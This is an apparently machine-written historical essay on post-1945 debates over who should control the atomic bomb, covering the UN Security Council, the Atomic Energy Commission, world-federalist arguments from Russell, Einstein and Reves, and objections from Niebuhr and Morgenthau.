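# World Government, International Agencies and the Monopoly of Dangerous Technology

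## The atomic bomb, the United Nations and the question of who should hold the weapon

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and governments had to decide who, if anyone, should hold the new weapon. Only the United States had the bomb, but Britain and Canada, its wartime partners, shared the essential knowledge. The United Nations, which the allies had designed to keep the peace after the war, hardly existed yet. Delegates had signed its Charter in San Francisco on 26 June, six weeks before Hiroshima, and it did not come into force until October.

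Some people wanted to give the bomb to the United Nations. *The atomic bombing of Japan*, a September 1945 article reprinted by Chatham House (Wimperis, 2025), proposed that the UN Security Council take authority over all uranium ore and control every plant capable of releasing atomic energy on a large scale. Critics replied that the UN was only an alliance of states that kept their armies, and that only a world government, with its own laws and forces above those of the states, could hold such a weapon. They included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), and Albert Einstein, who in October 1945 signed a letter calling the UN Charter "a tragic illusion" (Responsible Statecraft, 2020). Others thought that a specialised agency could control the bomb without governing anybody, or that a world government would also fail to control it. Similar disputes have followed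 over general disarmament, nuclear power, deep-seabed minerals and, recently, advanced artificial intelligence.

### Sovereignty, confederation and federation

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over its own territory, including the right to keep armed forces and to refuse or leave agreements. Sovereign states that want to act together can form an alliance, or a confederation, which is an alliance with a standing council. In both, the member governments carry out joint decisions with their own money, officials and soldiers, so a decision takes effect only as far as they consent. A federation, by contrast, has a central government that acts directly on individuals by taxing them, making laws for them and trying them in its own courts. The member states continue to exist and keep whatever powers they have not handed over.

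Writers in the 1940s explained the difference using the early history of the United States. The thirteen former colonies first united under the Articles of Confederation, which were in force from 1781 to 1789. According to the text that accompanies the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation*, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom and independence" and entered a "league of friendship" with the rest. Congress could decide on war but could not tax. It set each state's share of the costs in proportion to the value of its land and left the state legislatures to levy the money. It also requested soldiers by quota. These demands were legally binding, but the states met or ignored them as they pleased.

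In December 1787 Alexander Hamilton, who was campaigning for a new constitution, traced the trouble to making laws for states instead of for the people who live in them. Writing as Publius in *The Federalist 15*, he argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that penalties must be enforced by courts or soldiers. Officers can arrest a person and a judge can fine him, but a union needs an army to punish a state. If the union legislates only for states, every breach of the law therefore threatens a war. Hamilton also described how compliance decays. At first the states fell short by unequal amounts. Those that had given more then asked why they should carry more than their share and cut back too, until Congress had almost no means to operate.

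The convention that met in Philadelphia in May 1787 was supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation, but within weeks the delegates decided to replace them. Their Constitution gave the central government direct authority over citizens. Baratta (2004), in *The Politics of World Federation*, a history of the movement for a federal world government, shows that federalists in the 1940s hoped to change the United Nations in the same way. He finds in the Charter the flaw that Hamilton found in the Articles, which was that the central body dealt with states and had no direct authority over citizens.

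Baratta overstates the case when he adds that every state had a veto under the Articles. Nine of the thirteen states could decide on war, treaties and money, and only an amendment needed all thirteen. In practice, states vetoed decisions after the vote by not sending the men or the funds, and this ruined the confederation. The strongest members of the United Nations can both block a decision in the vote and decline to carry it out.

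### What the Charter gave the Security Council

The great powers had settled the outline of the new organisation well before the San Francisco conference. According to Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the proposal they agreed at Dumbarton Oaks between August and October 1944 set out the composition and powers of the Security Council. The United Nations Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of the members and does not mention atomic weapons.

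The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss questions of peace and security and make recommendations, while the Security Council can make decisions that all UN members agree, under Article 25, to carry out. In 1945 the Council had eleven members (it now has fifteen), of which five were permanent (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six were elected for two years. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may call on UN members to cut trade, transport and diplomatic relations with a state, and if that is not enough it may take military action. On paper this goes well beyond an ordinary alliance, since a country with no seat on the Council must obey decisions it did not vote on.

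The voting rule undoes much of this. In 1945 a decision on anything but procedure needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, which gave each of the five a veto. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so it can veto action against itself. The other members cannot remove the veto on their own, because an amendment to the Charter must be ratified by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members.

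The Council also has no army. In Article 43 the members agreed to make forces available to it, but only under special agreements that they still had to negotiate and that each state would then ratify by its own constitutional process. No state has ever concluded one. Until the agreements took effect, the five great powers were to consult one another about joint action, an interim arrangement that has lasted since 1945 and left enforcement to the states that held the veto. When the Council has wanted soldiers, it has had to find governments willing to lend them, as Congress did under the Articles of Confederation.

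Its authority over weapons was weaker still. Article 26 made the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the members. The American lawyer Edwin Borchard (1946), in *The Atomic Bomb*, concluded that the UN had no power to prohibit a state from manufacturing anything. The Charter also neither provides for withdrawal nor forbids it. The Articles of Confederation, by contrast, declared the union perpetual and barred the states from keeping more warships or troops in peacetime than Congress thought necessary, apart from a militia. In these respects the United Nations was looser than the confederation, which the Americans had given up as hopeless.

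### A commission that could only recommend

On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy (Truman Library, 1945). They accepted that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb. They also warned that no system of safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect forbidden use) would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would do the same, but would withhold industrial details until workable safeguards had been devised, because industrial uses and bomb-making rely on largely the same processes. They asked for a UN commission to prepare recommendations in stages, so that success at each stage would build the trust needed for the next.

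The Soviet Union joined the plan at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December, where the three governments present agreed to put the commission under the Security Council on security matters. The UN General Assembly passed *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none, with four of the 51 members not voting.

The new Atomic Energy Commission had one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus Canada. The UN General Assembly asked it for proposals on exchanging basic science, controlling atomic energy to keep its use peaceful, removing atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national armaments, and creating safeguards to protect the states that complied. The Commission was to "enquire" and "recommend", and it reported to the Council, which could give it directions on security and keep its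 reports secret. The Council also had to approve the Commission's rules of procedure, but this was a procedural matter, to which the veto did not apply.

Delegates openly acknowledged how little power the Commission would have. The UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946) records the American representative's statement that it "cannot compel action on the part of any State". The Philippine delegate, who had abstained when the proposal was in committee, asked how it would look if he appointed himself a commission, responsible to himself and reporting to himself. His objection had merit, because the same governments, apart from Canada, sat on both the Commission and the Security Council, and a permanent member that disliked a recommendation could stop it in the Council. He also objected that the Assembly would have no further say over the body it was creating, and wanted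 to send the whole matter to the Council openly.

The Commission then considered rival American and Soviet plans without reaching agreement. By the time the talks stopped in November 1949, the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic device (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

### Three meanings of monopoly

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, told the UN General Assembly in that January debate that science was no one nation's monopoly. Truman, Attlee and King had likewise declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of the new means of destruction. At the time, the United States owned every atomic bomb in the world. The statements are consistent with this only because "monopoly" can mean three things that need not occur together.

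A monopoly can mean an exclusive legal right, where a treaty or law permits only one body to hold the technology. It can mean exclusive physical possession, where only one body has the weapons or the plants. Or it can mean the power to stop rivals from getting them.

After the war the United States had the atomic bomb but little means of preventing other countries from building one. No treaty forbade it, and secrecy could only delay a determined country. American military planners acknowledged this in early 1946, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years with specialised equipment from abroad and fifteen to twenty without it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, sooner than either estimate.

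A body can also have legal authority over a weapon without physically controlling it. Under Wimperis's scheme, the Security Council would have had authority over the plants, while the United States, where the plants were, perhaps ran them as its trustee. The Council's authority would then have depended on American willingness to honour it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a related idea, in which the Security Council would control a pool of atomic bombs and all other atomic weapons would be forbidden. They could not work out where to keep the pool. The Council had no territory of its own, the powers were unlikely to agree on a single custodian, and dividing the bombs among several would give each of them a weapon ready for a surprise attack. The veto also left no lawful way to use the pool against a major aggressor.

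Knowledge of the bomb raised the same difficulty more directly. Borchard pointed out that the staff of any UN agency would still be nationals of their own countries, so giving the agency the secret of the bomb would mean giving it to the UN's members. He preferred a small group of men with no national ties, who would destroy bomb works everywhere and make none themselves. He conceded that only a superstate could carry out the inspections this required.

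Turlington (1946), in *International Control of the Atomic Bomb*, a comment in the same law journal, tried to combine all three meanings in one body. An international authority would be the sole producer of atomic energy and the sole distributor of plutonium and uranium 235, the materials used to make bombs. It could use force to seize any plant operating in defiance of it, without waiting for the Security Council to authorise each case. Turlington did not specify whose soldiers would do this, though the authority's ability to act against a great power would depend on it. In a full monopoly, only one body may lawfully hold or run the technology, and that body has the power to stop everyone else from doing so.

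### Four questions to ask of any such body

Whether a body has or could acquire such a monopoly depends on what it owns, what it can monitor, whom it can compel, and what happens when a strong state refuses to cooperate or leaves.

An international body could own the weapons, the plants, the raw material, or none of these. If it owns none of them, the technology stays in national hands and the body has to monitor it there, which makes inspection more important. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were pessimistic about inspection. They thought a government could gradually divert material from peaceful plants into weapons over a long period, and that even the most extensive inspection might miss it. They also doubted that any great power would trust the reports of foreign inspectors, and they did not consider even 99 per cent effective inspection a guarantee.

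Hamilton raised the question of how to compel obedience. A body that can give orders only to governments needs either their goodwill or an army. Turlington would have let an international tribunal punish any person, official or not, who defied the atomic authority. The authority could then enforce its rules through a court, if someone arrested the offender. For his more modest scheme of permanent inspection, he relied on each member state to pass the penal laws and provide the police, so the agency would again have to act against offenders through national governments.

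Wimperis expected little trouble from refusal. He thought a "bandit power" could hardly hide the enormous works needed to build a bomb, and that resolute paratroops would deal with it. That may be a fair answer for a small state. For a permanent member of the Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff could suggest only that all the other nations treat a violation as an act of war, regardless of any veto. They admitted that this would most probably mean atomic war, and that the United Nations system would have broken down by then. They wrote that the final solution was a world state to which all nations gave up enough sovereignty to secure the rule of law, but that this seemed out of reach.

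## The argument that only a world government could hold the bomb

On 18 August 1945, nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, two weekly papers printed similar demands. In the Glasgow *Forward*, Bertrand Russell asked for an international authority that alone would make atomic bombs. In New York, The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) called for a conference to set up a world government. Every state would surrender part of its sovereignty to this government, which would have final control over atomic energy. Over the next two years, Albert Einstein, the writer Emery Reves, a young war veteran named Cord Meyer and others developed this demand into an argument. They disagreed about how much the new government should do and how to create it, but none of them thought that the United Nations of 1945 could fill this role.

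### What the authority would hold

In his article, Russell proposed giving the authority the sole power to make atomic bombs and control of all the world's uranium. Governments would hand over every existing bomb and every plant for making them, and the authority would have armed forces to guard these and the ore. Russell thought such a body would be irresistible and that wars would end, apart from occasional brief revolts that it could easily put down. The authority would have a full monopoly in law, in possession and in power over rivals.

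He did not call this authority a government or mention the United Nations. He also did not say who would command the troops or who would choose the commanders. By October he was writing about a democratic world government.

Einstein went further and proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and commit to it all of their military strength, atomic or not. His article, written up by the broadcaster Raymond Swing for the *Atlantic Monthly*, is available as a reprint of 31 October 1945 in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. There is a practical reason to include all forces, since mines and plants have to stand on some state's territory, and a state with a large army can overrun the guards. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein proposed that member states keep only local police. The authority would mix their soldiers together and station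 them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments, so that local loyalties would not influence them.

The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, a former naval officer, reached the same position in *The Last Days of the United States*, one of nine articles he wrote after Hiroshima to explain the new weapon to the public. He wanted to abolish the veto and give the United Nations the "sole and sovereign power to possess atomic weapons". To those who disliked the idea of a superstate, he replied that national defence would now require the United States to scatter its cities into villages, move people by force to homes and jobs that the government chose, and keep its rockets secret by methods that no peacetime democracy could tolerate. He expected the country to become a police state if it relied on its own defences, so he did not see the loss of liberty as a special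 objection to world government.

### Why the United Nations would not do

Einstein opposed giving the secret of the bomb to the United Nations or to the Soviet Union. He compared doing so to giving half one's money to a prospective business partner, who might then use it to start a rival firm. He argued that the United States should instead announce at once that it would give the secret to a world government, to create a reason to form one. In a statement meant to clarify the article, he added that he wanted all knowledge of destructive weapons to help bring about a central organisation for security.

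The weakest part of Einstein's case was his talk of a secret. As Time reported that autumn, other scientists had already shown that only the manufacturing process was secret and that nobody could keep it so for long. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945), in *The Atomic Issue*, ruled out entrusting the secret to a commission for much the same reason. Einstein partly agreed, writing that the United States would not have the secret for very long because other countries had the men and the materials and could decide to use them. His argument is stronger if it concerns the weapons, the plants and the power to shut down other people's plants.

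In that form, the argument depended on what kind of body the United Nations was. *The Nation* thought that UN trusteeship of the bomb was the least that governments should accept but still far too little, because the Charter was "a collective agreement based on power". It cited the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow, who had said that the big nations had made laws from which they were exempt. *Sovereignty and Peace*, an article on the new Charter, described the Security Council as simply an alliance of its permanent members and quoted the American lawyer Grenville Clark, who had called such an alliance "a weak reed". The alliance would hold only while the great powers stayed united, and it would give states that felt threatened a motive to combine against it.

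The most exact statement of the defect is in Time's *Freedom from Attack*, which discussed plans for a postwar international police force before the quarrel over the bomb began. It observed that a confederation borrows all its strength from its members "on a demand note", meaning that they can withdraw it whenever they like. A confederation therefore either acts as a vigilante committee for its strong members or does not act. The remedy was a federation, but Time did not expect one soon because no nation was ready to trade its nationality for world citizenship.

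In October 1945 a conference that Clark had helped to call at Dublin, New Hampshire, drew the opposite conclusion. According to the summary in Borchard's *Atomic Bomb*, its declaration recognised that the United Nations was only a confederation and recommended replacing it with a true international government. The states would give up to this government their sovereign powers over the use of force, and it would have the federal right to make and administer laws that bound both states and individuals. The public letter that Einstein signed that month, which called the Charter a tragic illusion, also asked for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Its other signatories included Senator J. William Fulbright, the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann.

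### How much government

Emery Reves supplied the theory behind much of this. Einstein recommended Reves's book *The Anatomy of Peace* at the end of the 1945 article. The book was not about the bomb, but a review in The Spectator, *The Scapegoat* (1947), pointed out that its immense success came only after Hiroshima. Reves argued that war has a single cause, the unregulated contact of sovereign groups. Tribes, cities and nations all fight while they are sovereign. Wars between such units, he wrote, "cease the moment sovereign power is transferred" to a larger or higher unit (quoted in Fagley, *World Government vs. World Community*, republished in 2021). On this view, treaties, leagues and alliances cannot end war, because they leave sovereignty where it was.

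Reves's claim is too strong as a law of history. The American states transferred sovereign power in 1788 and still fought a terrible war in 1861. Reves could reply that the southern states had not really transferred it, but then no war could disprove the law, because any war would show that the transfer was incomplete. The argument about the bomb needs only the weaker claim that sovereign great powers are likely to go to war sooner or later. Einstein was more cautious in one respect, since he said that war was sure to come among powerful sovereign nations but would not say when.

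Most advocates wanted a limited world government, with powers only over war, weapons and what was needed to control them. A speaker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *World Government* wanted a body with even less authority than the American federal government had in 1787. Cord Meyer, who had lost an eye on Guam, led the largest American organisation with this programme, the United World Federalists. He had served the American delegate Harold Stassen at the San Francisco conference, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of his 1947 book, *Peace or Anarchy*. He was 27 when the book came out, and it went into five printings, according to Time's *In a Drawing Room*.

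*Meyer Sees a Political Union Of World in Our Generation* (The Harvard Crimson, 1949) summarises a speech in which Meyer listed the powers that the United Nations would need. It would have to prevent the use or threat of force, settle disputes and enforce the settlements, control military force, manage certain scientific processes including atomic power, and raise direct taxes. Taxation matters even in a plan to prevent war, because a government that cannot tax has to borrow, as Congress did under the Articles of Confederation.

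Meyer's list also shows that even a world government with a narrow purpose would have to run part of every country's industry and collect money from every country's citizens. Einstein, too, had trouble deciding where its powers should end. In 1945 he wanted it to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war, and he named Argentina and Spain. He exempted the Soviet Union, where he admitted that a minority ruled, because he thought conditions there did not threaten world peace. By 1947 he preferred to limit the world government to security, though he was not sure this would be possible and thought it might need some economic powers.

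### The argument in steps

None of these writers set the argument out formally. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

1. A body has a monopoly of the bomb only if it can stop any rival from making one.
2. A commission of sovereign states has no power of its own to do this. Its members lend it soldiers and money, and they can refuse.
3. The likeliest rivals are the strongest members, on whose loans the commission most depends.
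4. The commission's monopoly therefore lasts only while its strongest members agree.
5. A body with more power of its own than any state would not need their agreement, and such a body would be a world government.

The first premise is close to a definition, and the main objection to it is that governments might accept less than a monopoly. A commission that delayed every rival by twenty years would be valuable even if it never had a monopoly.

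The second premise was true of the United Nations in 1945, but it is less clearly true of every body short of a government. If an agency owned the mines and plants, as the American Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 proposed, a member could take them back only by open seizure. A world government's power could also be withdrawn, in a sense, because it would depend on soldiers from the member countries, who may side with their own people. Einstein's mixed regiments were an attempt to deal with this. The difference between a commission and a government may lie in how hard it is for members to take back the power they have given it.

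Heinlein would have rejected the third premise. He thought that any industrial nation with uranium could soon destroy the United States, and he named Belgium and Canada as potentially stronger than the Big Five. *The Nation* also feared a single nation "small or large". If they were right, the great powers would have a common interest in stopping small ones, and a commission might serve that purpose quite well. For three decades events supported the premise. The first five states to test a bomb were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose governments now hold the five permanent seats on the Security Council. In 1974 India became the first state outside this group to test one.

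The fourth step follows from the others, but it does not establish how long the agreement will last. States can keep agreeing for a long time if they fear the alternative enough. The advocates needed Reves's claim about sovereign states, or a milder form of it, to conclude that a monopoly that depends on agreement will fail.

The fifth step describes a body that would be strong enough, but gives no reason to think that anyone could create it or that it would keep the peace afterwards. Niebuhr and a group of Soviet scientists both attacked the advocates on these points. The step also leaves out another way to do without agreement, which Russell saw from the start, in which one state holds the monopoly and imposes it on the rest.

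### Detection and punishment

A simple calculation shows what the advocates thought a commission lacked. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a forbidden bomb. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect the work, *r* the chance that anyone punishes the government once they have detected it, *L* the loss it would suffer from the punishment, and *G* what it would gain from the bomb. If it weighs only expected gains and losses, it is deterred when

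*d* × *r* × *L* > *G*.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose inspection is very good, with *d* at 0.95, *L* at 10 and *G* at 3. If the chance of punishment is only 0.2, because the offender is a great power with allies and a veto, the left side is 1.9, below *G*, and the government builds the bomb. If the chance of punishment is 0.9, the left side is 8.55, above *G*, and the government is deterred.

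Better inspection alone would not deter the government in the first case. Even if the inspectors never missed a violation, the left side would rise only to 2, and the government would be deterred only if *r* rose above about 0.32. In the second case, where punishment is nearly certain, inspectors would need to catch just over a third of violations. Most of the official discussion in 1946 concerned *d*, but the critics' complaint was about *r*. They thought a commission could report a great power's violation accurately and no punishment would follow.

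The calculation leaves out some things, including the advantage inspectors gain by finding a plant early. Other states are more likely to act against a plant that is still under construction, because they can bomb or seize it without fear of atomic retaliation. Once the first bombs are ready, punishment may mean atomic war. Early detection can thus raise *r*, but only by making action less dangerous, and some government still has to decide to act.

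The gain also depends on the arrangement, because a state that secretly built a few bombs could dominate the rest if nobody else had any. If *G* were 9 instead of 3, even the government that faced a 0.9 chance of punishment would go ahead. This gives the authority a reason to keep bombs itself, as Russell proposed, instead of destroying them all. Einstein thought in 1947 that the United Nations should have the bomb once it had its own armed forces, but only to deter an atomic attack by an aggressor or by rebellious nations.

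The advocates expected a world government to make *r* high because it could act without anyone's vote. Its police would arrest the director of the secret plant, and if his national government protected him, the world government's army would outnumber the national one. This works only after the great powers have disarmed, and even then a large enough region could revolt. Einstein opposed letting any member secede and conceded that this risked civil war.

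### Consent, with or without the Soviet Union

In 1945 Einstein hoped that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would agree to form a world government. Because the Soviet Union did not have the bomb and distrusted those who did, he proposed inviting it to write the first draft of the constitution. One American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate the text, since he believed that three men could succeed where six or seven would probably fail. Smaller nations could join afterwards or stay out in perfect safety. He rejected a gradual approach because the Americans would keep the bomb secret while they took one small step at a time, and the Russians would see the secrecy but not the intention behind it. Time noted that practical internationalists met the suggestion of a committee of three with "a polite silence".

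The freedom to stay out was a flaw in Einstein's scheme, because a monopoly on the bomb must cover outsiders too. He did not explain whether the world government could inspect or disarm a country that had never joined. His wish to intervene in Argentina and Spain suggests that he would have allowed it, in which case staying out would give a state little protection.

Others hoped to create a world government by amending the UN Charter. The speaker in the Dartmouth magazine wanted the United Nations to have the power to enforce its decisions, and Einstein also preferred to strengthen the existing organisation for the sake of continuity. But any permanent member could block an amendment and so keep its veto. The Dublin declaration avoided this legal difficulty by proposing a new organisation, but the same governments would have had to join it.

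By 1947 Einstein had stopped expecting Soviet consent. He thought the Soviet leaders feared that any supranational authority would threaten their social system, and that they would resist one in atomic energy or any other field. He proposed inviting them to join a world government and, if they declined, forming a partial one without them. This government would keep no military secrets and would admit Soviet observers to every session at which it made laws or policy. It would not penalize countries for staying out. Its people would elect their representatives by secret ballot, so that the representatives would not answer to governments. Einstein admitted that he saw "great peril in such a course", but he thought such a union would be less likely than a single state to start a war, because its interests would be more diverse. He also thought the Russians would change their minds once they saw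 that they could not stop it.

The plan was dangerous on the argument's own premises. The Soviet Union, the likeliest rival, would be outside the world government, armed and under no obligation to it, and Einstein assumed that it would soon have its own bomb. As long as it stayed outside, the government would be a large alliance with an unusually strong constitution, without a monopoly on the bomb. Einstein was relying on the Soviet Union being attracted to join, whereas the original argument had held that only superior power would be enough. His plan was also hard to reconcile with his wish to build on the United Nations, since the Soviet Union could veto the necessary amendments to the UN Charter.

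In a 1947 interview with the French journal Fédération, Reves insisted that every nation should be involved, and he worried that European enthusiasm for the United States might offend the Soviet Union. He was encouraged by the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky's statement that a stable peace required states to delegate some powers to a supranational authority. Later that year, Einstein noted that another Soviet diplomat, Andrei Gromyko, had rejected the idea that national sovereignty was incompatible with the atomic age, and Gromyko's answer was a better guide to Soviet policy than Vyshinsky's statement.

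### Russell and the threat of war

Russell had called the voluntary route utopian in his first article, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. He then described a "less Utopian and less desirable" route. For a few years only the United States would have the bomb, and it could use that time to insist that every other country disarm, unless that country entered a close military alliance with it and shared its military secrets. He thought one or two wars might be necessary but would be brief. A new League of Nations could then form under American leadership. He doubted that the United States would do this, because it had too much respect for international justice.

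Over the next three years Russell returned to the idea in speeches and articles, and scholars have disputed ever since whether he was calling for a preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions: urging war against the Soviet Union outright, urging the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control and expecting it to give in, and urging the same threat but expecting it to refuse. Perkins finds that Russell never took the first position and publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. In a speech of December 1947, for example, Russell wanted an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and was inclined to think it would acquiesce.

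Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusal of the American plan for atomic control. In March he supported threatening war but gave no opinion on whether the threat would succeed. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but still endorsed the threat. Perkins regards this letter as the only place where Russell took the third position. In November, answering a question at Westminster School in London, he compared going to war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, going to war afterwards, and submitting, and plainly preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war. He denied it, and Perkins thinks he was right to, because the choice applied only if Soviet aggression continued and he had recommended stronger Western defences in the same talk.

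Other scholars have been harsher. Perkins reports that Alan Ryan held that Russell's proposals always included the probability of war, and that Douglas Lackey argued that an ultimatum demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty hardly differs from a plain call for war. Perkins answers Lackey that Russell was asking the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep socialism. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the right to keep armed forces is a large part of sovereignty, and Einstein judged that the Soviet leaders did not believe their system could survive without it. An ultimatum is likely to end in war if the other side takes it as a demand for its own destruction, even if its author expects otherwise.

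Perkins's distinction matters more for judging Russell than for judging the policy. A man who expects a threat to succeed is not choosing war, but the Soviet government would have yielded only if it believed the West would attack. Russell acknowledged in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". His private expectations were also less steady than his public ones. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to the writer Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, and that he would not dream of advocating it. That November he told the House of Lords that the Soviet Union would surely see the case for international control if someone put it convincingly.

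Russell's later statements confused the record further. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said that he had forgotten the whole episode. Perkins does not believe that Russell had forgotten the policy, which Russell had admitted in print in 1951, and suspects that he wanted to distract attention from the letter's contents. That suspicion is a guess about motive, though it fits the dates.

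Like Russell, Burnham (1947) looked to American power. In *The Struggle for the World*, he argued that a genuine world government was necessary but not yet possible, and that the only real alternatives were communist conquest and a democratic order led by the United States and backed by atomic weapons. In the calculation above, *r* could be high for only a few years, while the West could punish the Soviet Union with relatively little harm to itself. Both men wanted to use those years, which ended with the Soviet test of August 1949. Russell had also mentioned a milder course in October 1945, in which the United States would keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that agreed not to make bombs. Perkins sees this as anticipating NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949.

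### Heinlein's patrol

Four years before Hiroshima, Heinlein wrote a story in which the threat succeeds. Panshin records in *Sympathy for the Devil* that *Solution Unsatisfactory* (cited here in Baen's edition) first appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in May 1941, under the pseudonym Anson MacDonald. The weapon is a radioactive dust that the Americans supply to Britain, and it kills everyone in Berlin. Clyde Manning, an army officer and former congressman, warns the president that any modern laboratory could copy the dust and produce it in quantity within ninety days.

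The cabinet then has the same argument that people had about the bomb in 1945. The secretary of labor wants to call a world constitutional convention and hand the dust to a democratic commonwealth, which would be stronger than the League of Nations because it would have the weapon. Manning replies that most of the world's people have no experience of democracy and that such a body would arm the whole world for suicide. He proposes a military dictatorship over the world, and calls it that. The president sides with him and orders every country to disarm. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's successor to the Soviet Union, pretends to comply and attacks with dust of its own. More than 800,000 people die in Manhattan. The Americans win partly by luck, because a lost crew dusts the city with the enemy's only plant.

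Manning and the president do not want the United States to keep this power because they expect it to turn the country into an empire. They create a Commission of World Safety, whose members serve for life and swear to preserve the peace of the world. A Peace Patrol enforces its rulings from the air. The plan is to recruit young men of every nation, train them in loyalty to the commission alone and post them anywhere except their own countries. But the commission depends on an American statute, which Congress twice comes close to repealing. When the president dies in a plane crash, his successor, accompanied by a senator who has tried to use the Patrol to recover confiscated foreign property, demands Manning's resignation and arrests him. Manning takes the new president to the window and shows him six bombers over the Capitol, none with a pilot born in America. Manning becomes dictator of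 the world, but he has a bad heart and no successor, and almost everyone hates him.

The story illustrates a difficulty in the design, though fiction is not evidence of what would happen. While the commission depended on Congress, its strongest member could abolish it or turn it to its own ends, as the critics of the United Nations would later complain. Manning could resist only because his pilots felt no loyalty to the United States. Einstein's mixed regiments, stationed away from home, would also have been free of national loyalties, and could have obeyed a usurper as readily as a lawful council. Einstein wrote in 1945 that "of course" he feared the tyranny of a world government, but that he feared another war more.

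## Objections that a world government could not be created or could not keep the peace

Many critics of world government in the late 1940s hoped it would come eventually. Fagley, writing for American Protestants in April 1946, reported that church leaders had already made world government one of their long-term aims, alongside a world community with shared moral principles. But the critics doubted that anyone could set it up in time to control the bomb, and several thought the attempt would make war more likely.

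Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) set out much of this case in *The Absolute Weapon*, about six months after Hiroshima. Two of the book's five contributors, all Yale scholars, discussed world government at some length: Percy Corbett, in his essay on international organisation, and William Fox, in his on the control of atomic weapons.

### Community before government

Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the idea in *The Nation* in March 1946, seven months after the magazine had called for a world government. According to Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr thought social contract theory had misled advocates of world government by suggesting that people create a political community by agreeing to a constitution. He believed that every community had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone deliberately altered or extended it.

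Reinhold Niebuhr's *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) rests on two propositions. Nobody can create a government by decree, although a tyrant can sometimes impose one, and a government can do only a limited amount to unite a community. Laws and police can deal with a few offenders because most people already accept the community the laws belong to. This is a serious problem for the plan to have world police arrest the director of a secret bomb plant, which would work only if his own nation regarded him as a criminal rather than a patriot.

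The advocates hoped that fear of the bomb would replace a shared history. Fagley replied that hardly anyone feared atomic war in general. Americans feared the bombs that the Soviet Union might build and Russians feared the ones that the United States had, so fear divided them. The American founders had feared Britain, France and Spain, and the early *Federalist* papers recommended union as protection against those powers, but a world government would have no foreign powers to unite against. Fagley also observed that relations between the great powers had worsened much faster than efforts to control atomic energy had advanced, and events during the rest of the decade confirmed this.

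The federalists answered that institutions help to make communities. This is partly true. A state can turn people who share little into a nation by sending them to the same schools and conscripting them into the same army. France is an example, since many of its people could not speak French at the time of the Revolution. But kings had put France together over centuries, largely by war and inheritance, so it fits Niebuhr's proviso about tyrants better than the model of a constitutional convention. The federalists preferred the American example, but Fox pointed out that the United States had gone through a long and bloody civil war while perfecting its federal system.

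Their other answer was that a limited government needs less unity than a full one. People can agree to ban private armies without agreeing about religion or property. The political theorist David Held later made a similar claim about global democracy. Scheuerman's *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists* quotes him as saying that global democracy needs a commitment to democracy but no consensus on a wide range of beliefs. This answer is reasonable for a government that delivers mail or sets shipping rules. But a government that controls the bomb has to decide when to use force against a nation, and people are least willing to let strangers outvote them on that decision.

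### Morgenthau's two conclusions

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer and the best-known American theorist of power politics, argued both for a world state and against attempting one in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, summarises his reasoning that permanent peace requires a world state, which cannot exist until there is a world community, and that such a community cannot form until national leaders ease the conflicts between them through skilful diplomacy.

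Later writers often remembered only that Morgenthau thought a world state was out of reach. Scheuerman emphasises that Morgenthau also thought atomic war had made the existing system of states obsolete, and that anyone who cared about human survival would have to work towards a world state. Morgenthau did not expect shared moral language to be enough, because people in different countries might all condemn aggression and still disagree violently about who had committed it. Their national experiences led them to interpret the same principle differently.

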